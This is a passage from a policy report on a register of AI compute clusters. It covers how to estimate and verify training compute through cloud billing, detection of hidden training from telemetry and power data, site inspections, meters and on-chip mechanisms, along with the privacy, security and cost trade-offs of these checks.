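Erben and colleagues would require developers to use both formulas. For 23 models with enough published information, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The main text recommends reporting their geometric mean (the square root of their product), while an annex recommends the harmonic mean. The inconsistency hardly matters: for DeepSeek-V3, assuming 50% utilization in the hardware formula, the geometric mean would be 3.95 × 10^24 FLOP and the harmonic mean 3.88 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues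 would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute.

Requiring both formulas makes false reporting harder, because the developer has to invent consistent figures for chips, hours, parameters and tokens. But Erben and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch as implausible only when the results differ by more than a factor of ten. That seems far too generous when the average difference is a factor of 1.4. A developer could understate its chip-hours fivefold and stay within the limit. An agency could ask for an explanation whenever the results differ by more than a factor of two, and most honest developers would not have to give one.

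### What a cloud provider can see

When a developer rents chips from a provider, the provider has its own records of how many the developer used and for how long. These records are useful because the developer can't alter them, unless the two are the same company or work closely together.

Billing data show who paid, for which chips and for how many hours. The network configuration shows whether the customer could use the chips as one cluster, and traffic between the chips shows whether the customer used them that way. Power data show when the chips were heavily used. The provider can collect all of this without reading the customer's files, so it usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has, how many tokens it was trained on or what it is for.

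A provider can use these records to calculate an upper limit on the compute a customer used. Suppose a customer rents 64 H100s for 90 days. At peak speed, the chips could perform 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20% to 60% utilization, they would perform between 1 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider can be certain that the customer didn't perform 10^24 FLOP on these chips, but not whether the customer passed 10^23, the amount that could substantially modify a leading public model.

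Inference on the same machines makes the estimate harder. The following record is invented and describes one month on the thirteen servers:

| Use | Chip-hours | Utilization | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trains a model | 30,000 | 38% | 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| A company runs a chatbot | 28,000 | 10% | 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Idle | 16,880 | 0% | None |
| Total | 74,880 | 19% on average | 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP |

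The provider's bills would show the hours for each customer. An official who assumed that all 58,000 rented hours went into training at 40% utilization would get 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about twice the laboratory's real figure. If the laboratory and the company were one customer, the bills wouldn't separate the two uses. Separating uses is even harder when two programs share a chip, because the standard readings don't show how much of the work belongs to each. Erben and colleagues would then use the peak speed of the shortest number format involved, which gives a deliberately high estimate.

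Reporting on use should begin with chip-hours per customer, which providers already calculate for billing. If the total is high enough to matter, the agency can ask the customer about utilization and the type of work.

### One customer, several providers

When a customer rents 40 H100s from each of three providers, an agency can detect the customer by adding up the rentals, provided all three providers report the customer under the same company registration number.

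This works only if providers report customers whose use is well below the threshold. A cluster of 102 H100s running all month uses about 73,000 chip-hours. If providers reported every customer above 10,000 chip-hours a month (about 14 chips in continuous use), a customer would have to divide that work among at least eight providers to avoid being reported. The total would still be only an upper limit on the compute used for any one project, since a customer's rentals may be for unrelated projects. A customer could also rent through subsidiaries or from providers abroad. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so a European agency would need foreign cooperation to track much of what European developers do.

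Adding up rentals requires knowing who the customers are. Banks already check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering, and Executive Order 14110 included a basic version of this check for computing. It required American cloud providers to identify any foreign person who used their infrastructure to train a highly capable model, and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce.

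In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put this into practice. Providers would have had to determine which customers were foreign, collect those customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and verify their identities. They would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

The proposal addressed foreign threats, so it would have been poorly suited to a domestic register. An American company that split a training job among three American providers wouldn't have appeared in any of the reports. A domestic rule has to cover all large customers, wherever they come from, and it should include their parent companies and real owners. It could exempt anyone who rents only a few chips, which would spare almost all of a provider's customers.

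### Telling training from inference

Chip-hours don't show whether a customer trained a model or ran one. Using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network is a sign of training, but at about a hundred chips, the size of the job does little to distinguish the two. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise training from physical readings, without access to the model or its data.

Training has a recognisable pattern because of the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and uses more energy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, then trained a program that distinguished training runs from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

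It also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training runs. Suppose a provider applied it to 1,000 inference jobs and 20 hidden training jobs. It would probably flag all or nearly all of the training jobs and about 31 of the inference jobs, so about three in five flags would be wrong. The provider could use the flags to decide whom to ask, but not as sufficient grounds to accuse anyone.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to evade their own program with 20 types of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested each type on a version of the program that had not been trained on it. Average accuracy was still 92.2%, but it fell to between 43% and 87% for the five hardest types. The largest machines in the study had eight chips, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a cluster of a hundred. The program was also much less accurate when they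 trained it on consumer chips and tested it on data center chips.

The readings come from software on the machine, which suits a cloud provider checking its customers. An operator that wanted to hide its own training could send false readings unless the hardware prevented it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and measuring the current 10 million times a second. Five seconds of measurements were enough to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models new to their program.

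The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the software updated the parameters, because chips spend that step mostly moving data in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training. For each one, they used a detection program trained on the other three. The program caught at least 99% of the training in three cases. The fourth disguise mixed a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. The program caught between 48% and 88% of this training, or at least 98% with an extra rule that looked for the drop in power. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

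These results come from one chip in a laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. A step in a large training run can last longer than five seconds, so a short recording at a real site might miss the update. Longer recordings would fix this, but an agency would still have to install sensors on the power cables and keep anyone from tampering with them.

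A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect training from building-level power data. During training, chips repeat the same steps together, so the building's power use rises and falls at a fairly steady rate. The detector searches for that rate and follows it as it drifts. The method was tested on simulated power data for a building with one main job and several smaller ones, and it still needs testing on a real meter.

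Reinforcement learning could complicate all of these methods. A developer that uses most of its compute to generate attempts and only occasionally updates the model will produce long stretches of inference with short bursts of training. This pattern closely resembles the disguise that was hardest to detect, even though the developer isn't hiding anything. If the agency needs to know how much compute went into the model, it has to include the compute used to generate attempts, and it will usually need the developer's records to distinguish those attempts from answers to customers.

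## Checking reports and protecting the register

A report states where a cluster is, how much hardware it has and sometimes how much work it has done. An inspector can confirm the location and hardware by looking. Use leaves fewer traces, and the checks that can confirm it cost more and expose more of what companies want to keep private. It makes sense to start with the cheapest check and go further only when something doesn't match the report.

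| Check | Claim it tests | Ready in 2026? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, power and floor-space records | Existence, rough capacity | Yes | Suppliers, electricity use |
| Site visits | Existence, capacity | Yes | Building layout, security arrangements |
| Operator's logs | Use | Yes, if the operator is honest | Customers and their hours |
| Independent power and network meters | Use | Power meters yes, for rough estimates; full network monitoring no | Working patterns, possibly data traffic |
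| Measurement built into chips | Use, location | Only in forms that an owner could tamper with | Amount of computation, possibly parts of the model |
| Re-running declared work | Use | No, still research | Code, data and the model itself |

### Comparing records

The agency can check every entry against other records without visiting the site. Suppose a company declares 104 H100s, but sales records show that it received 160, and the meter for its server room has peaked at 200 kilowatts. The thirteen servers needed for 104 chips draw at most 133 kilowatts, while the twenty needed for 160 can draw 204. Both outside records are consistent with 160 chips, so the declaration is probably wrong, though the company may simply have filled in the form before its second delivery.

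Floor space is a weaker check. At the density of a typical 10-megawatt site, 104 H100s need about 20 square metres, so a lease for 400 square metres would raise a question. But a small room doesn't rule out a large cluster, because one Vera Rubin rack is about the size of a wardrobe and counts as 637 H100-equivalents.

Company accounts can help too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes financial audits and plausibility tests among its supplementary checks. For example, a major AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations should raise questions. Owners can forge documents, but they have to deceive the supplier, the accountant and the insurer as well as the agency.

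### Random site visits

The agency picks entries to visit by lottery and gives little notice. The inspector counts the servers and compares their serial numbers with the annex to the entry. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, Shavit (2023) adds an inspection for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building could instead remove any storage that holds sensitive data and send the selected servers to a neutral site.

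Inspectors need to look for listed chips on the floor and also pick servers on the floor and look for them on the list. The first check shows that the owner hasn't sold the declared chips, but it doesn't reveal undeclared ones, and an owner with something to hide is more likely to declare too few chips than too many. Serial numbers also let inspectors catch an owner who moves the same servers from one site to the next ahead of each visit.

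At large sites, inspectors can also talk to staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests privately showing employees the parts of a declaration they know about and asking whether these are correct. If all the meetings are the same length, the employer can't tell who reported a problem.

Both *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rate physical inspections as feasible with existing technology. The main limit is labour. If two officials spend two days on each visit, including travel and the report, sixty visits take 240 working days, or slightly more than one full-time job. An inspection also shows only what was there that day. Security cameras could cover the time between visits, but that would be excessive for a hospital with 104 chips.

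### What sixty visits can find

Suppose the register has 400 entries and 5% of them, or 20, are false. The chance that random visits find at least one is approximately:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of false entries)^(number of visits)

If 5% of entries are false, 60 visits have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. The exact figure is 96%, because inspectors don't visit the same site twice. The size of the register hardly matters. Sixty visits would also have a 95% chance of finding a false entry in a register of 4,000 if 5% were false.

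The result assumes that inspectors recognise every false entry they visit. If they miss one in five, the chance of finding a false entry falls to about 91%. Finding one doesn't identify the other nineteen, but the visits do give the agency a rough estimate of how many there are. If three of the 60 entries visited were false, the best estimate would be 20 in the whole register, but anything from about 4 to 56 would be plausible.

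Random visits work much less well when false entries are rare:

| False entries among 400 | Chance that 60 random visits find at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 96% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 1 | 15% |

The last row matters most because a company that declares 2,000 H100s and has 20,000 is a much more serious problem than twenty universities that each forgot one server. If the company's entry is the only false one, the agency has an 85% chance of missing it in any one year, and only a 56% chance of finding it within five years of fresh random draws.

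The agency can improve these odds by choosing some of the sites itself. It could rank entries by size, recent growth and discrepancies with other records, then visit the top 20 and draw the other 40 visits at random. If the ranking has a 50% chance of placing the important false entry in the top 20, the chance of finding it rises from 15% to 55%. The check on the remaining entries would be slightly weaker. In the example with 20 false entries, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 96% to 90% if none of them were in the top 20.

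The random visits are still necessary because an owner who learns how the ranking works can try to stay out of the top 20. There will be few sites in the largest class, so the agency can visit each one every year instead of choosing among them at random.

### Logs kept by the operator

A visit reveals little about what the chips did last month, so the agency needs the operator's billing and scheduling records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. A job of 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, so a provider could set its first warning at 35,000 H100-hours.

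But the operator writes these logs and could change them before an audit. The agency could make this harder by having the operator send it a hash of the log every night. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but if the agency later asks for a particular week's log, it can check that nobody has edited it since the operator sent the hashes.

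This doesn't help if the log was false when the operator wrote it. Customers' invoices provide a check on a cloud company's log, but a company that uses its own chips has no such invoices.

### Independent meters

A power meter gives the agency a record that the operator didn't write. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests fitting electricity meters to the units that supply each server to measure how many hours the chips were active. The agency then checks whether declared work explains those hours:

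chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × highest plausible utilization)

Suppose a laboratory's H100s were active for 30,000 chip-hours in a month, and it truthfully declares a training job of 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP that ran at 38% utilization. If the agency assumes that a good team could have reached 50%, the job accounts for only about 23,000 chip-hours. The other 7,000 look suspicious even though the laboratory did nothing wrong. A dishonest laboratory could use those 7,000 chip-hours for up to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP of secret work each month, or about 10^23 FLOP over eight months.

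Assuming 40% utilization instead would leave only about 1,200 hours unexplained, but a team that had secretly learned to reach 50% could then hide more work. This problem has no simple fix, because utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, and power readings don't convert directly into a number of operations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector temporarily review the code to confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record their power use at the same time. Afterwards, the agency would need only the power readings and would ask questions if the pattern changed. An operator that often updates its software would need frequent new reviews.

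A single power meter for a whole building is cheap, but it also counts the electricity used for cooling and lighting. Measuring each chip separately could require changes to the server. Metering each server is a reasonable compromise, and a cluster at the reporting threshold would need only thirteen meters. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

Owners may worry that the meters could spy on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows a solution from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors read the devices on site with the owner present. The owner could also open a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions.

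Network monitoring exposes more, because devices called network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between servers for an analyst to check against the declared work. This works only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Monitoring all traffic between chips would also require new hardware, because some connections are built into the same package as the chips.

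A less intrusive option is to limit the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The slow links would hinder large training runs but still allow text-based inference. However, 128 H100s exceed the 10^17 FLOP/s threshold, so this wouldn't restrict what a single small cluster can do.

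### Measurement built into chips

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and network traffic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, engineers designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware (its built-in control software). They are good enough for checking reports from a cooperative cloud company, but they are weak evidence when an owner wants to cheat.

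In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more secure design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret key that the device uses to sign its reports. The processor could certify that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train without revealing the exact number, which would answer many objections about trade secrets. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that technical problems remain and that early versions may be less secure.

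*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, plus four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If the work started in late 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034, so a register that starts now can't depend on them.

A trusted server could also help prove where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024, estimates that this check would take two to four years to introduce. The check could show that a chip had left the country, but not which building it was in.

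Shavit proposes recording the work itself. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage and save a hash of the copy. An inspector would later collect the hash and ask the developer for training records that explain it. Only some chips need inspecting, and the number follows from almost the same calculation as for site visits:

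chips to inspect = ln(1 − desired chance) ÷ ln(1 − share of chips with evidence)

The share of chips with evidence of the training run is the share used in the run multiplied by the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one copy. If a chip saves one copy every ten days on average, that chance is 95% over a month.

The method works best for very large training runs. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could cover a future world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The estimate assumes that an inspector checks 1,000 chips a year and that a 90% chance of detection within a month is good enough, and it covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit.

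For a country with a million H100s and a limit of 10^23 FLOP, the same formula gives about 760,000 chip inspections a year, which would require about 760 inspectors. A smaller training run uses fewer chips, so inspectors have to check many more chips to find one that was used in it. The method is therefore poorly suited to a threshold as low as 10^17 FLOP/s. It also needs security features that many older chips lack and a way to exempt work such as climate modelling.

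### Re-running a sample of declared work

The most intrusive check is to repeat part of a training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains. An auditor would pick one, run the declared code on the declared data from that point, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, but repeating a sample takes much less. One percent of a 10^23 FLOP job is 10^21 FLOP, which takes an eight-chip H100 server about four days at 40% utilization, provided the model fits in its memory. The result may differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because chips don't always repeat a calculation identically.

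A developer could also prepare a false record, for example by writing "training" code that loads finished parameters hidden in the data. One defence is to require the developer to start from random parameters and process the data in a random order, both of which the auditor must be able to confirm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that this doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. Researchers have so far tested the defences only in limited experiments.

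Even a perfect match proves only that the declared work happened. The cluster may also have done other work, so the agency would still need meters to account for the remaining hours. The auditor also needs access to the code, the data and the model, preferably on a computer that both sides trust. A domestic agency should save this check for a serious dispute with a large developer.

### Objections and safeguards

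The first security objection is that foreign spies could use a list of every large cluster to choose which companies to hack, and saboteurs could use it to choose which buildings to attack. Epoch AI already publicly lists 99 of the largest sites, so the register would add little about those. But it would reveal hundreds of smaller sites with fewer guards, and inspection reports might describe their weak points.

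**Collecting fewer details** reduces the damage from a leak. The agency doesn't need floor plans, the names of security staff or the purpose of each project. The drawback is that it may have to write to every owner again when it has a new question.

Tiered access limits what any one person can steal or misuse. An analyst could see chip counts without addresses, and an inspector could see only the sites on this month's list. The system would record every search for an outside auditor to review. These measures would also help guard against officials abusing the register, a danger that Sastry and colleagues raise about chip registries. But tiered access slows the agency down. During a cyberattack at night, the duty officer may need addresses and chip types immediately, so the agency needs an emergency procedure, which somebody could also misuse.

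Companies also worry about trade secrets. A competitor could learn about a company's plans for next year from an order for 5,000 chips, and any rival cloud company would value a list of its large customers. **Aggregate publication** means the agency publishes totals instead of individual entries. Totals can still reveal too much. If a region has 12,000 H100-equivalents and only two owners, the one with 5,000 can work out that the other has 7,000. A simple rule would be to publish a regional total only if it covers at least five owners and none has more than half. Outside researchers could not then check individual entries, and the published figures might omit the regions with the biggest sites.

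Checks on use can expose information about customers who have done nothing to attract attention. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that governments could use monitoring hardware to spy on people and suppress legitimate work. Chip-hours reveal much less than code or data, but they do show that a law firm or a newspaper rented a large cluster in a particular week. The agency should see customers' names only above a high level of use, and should need a written reason to ask for anything more. It will then miss some harmful work by small customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

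Small operators have a legitimate complaint about fixed costs. Suppose meters and the staff time to manage them cost $20,000 per site. This is about $190 per chip for an owner of 104 H100s and 20 cents per chip for an owner of 100,000. **Lighter duties near the threshold** would keep the cost in proportion:

| Cluster size | Duties | What the agency could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s | Declaration, confirmation twice a year, occasional random visit | 10^23 FLOP of undeclared work, which takes 3 to 29 days |
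| 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s | The same, plus logs with nightly hashes | Work left out of the logs from the start |
| Above 10^19 FLOP/s | The same, plus a visit every year, power meters and confirmation every three months | Work within the meters' margin of error |

Operators of every size that rent out chips would still report their large customers, since customers could otherwise spread a job over several small providers. The rules in the first row give up the most oversight, in order to avoid putting meters in every university. An owner with 900 H100s could substantially modify a leading public model in a few days, and the routine checks would not show it.

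### How often to update entries

A correct entry becomes wrong when the owner buys more chips. The compute used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months, but some of that growth came from longer runs, so clusters have probably grown more slowly. The table shows, for two growth rates, what share of a cluster's real capacity an old entry would still include.

| Age of entry | Doubling every six months | Doubling every year |
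|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 84% |
| 6 months | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months | 25% | 50% |

An annual update is too slow for the fastest-growing sites, but most small clusters don't grow steadily. A hospital may keep the same 104 chips for four years, while a start-up doubles its capacity in one delivery. Confirmation twice a year is enough for most owners if the 30-day notice for new clusters also covers certain changes to existing ones:

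- a signed order that would raise the site's capacity by 20%, or by 10,000 H100-equivalents if that is less
- a sale, closure or move that removes at least 20% of the capacity
- a new owner, operator or parent company
- a new network link that joins the cluster to another one under the definition in the law

The limit of 10,000 is for the largest sites. At New Carlisle, with 690,000 H100-equivalents, a 20% increase would be 138,000, which is more than most countries' largest cluster. At a site with 104 H100s, 20% is 21 chips, or three more servers. The agency should measure growth from the last reported figure, because otherwise an owner could add two servers at a time and never have to report between confirmations.

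Theft needs a faster report, perhaps within three days, because the chips may soon be running somewhere else. An owner who replaces a faulty chip with another of the same type can wait until the next confirmation to update the serial numbers. New tenants and new software don't change the entry.

If an owner misses a confirmation, the agency should keep the entry, mark it as out of date and move it up the list for a visit. The owner may have sold the chips to somebody who now has to report them.
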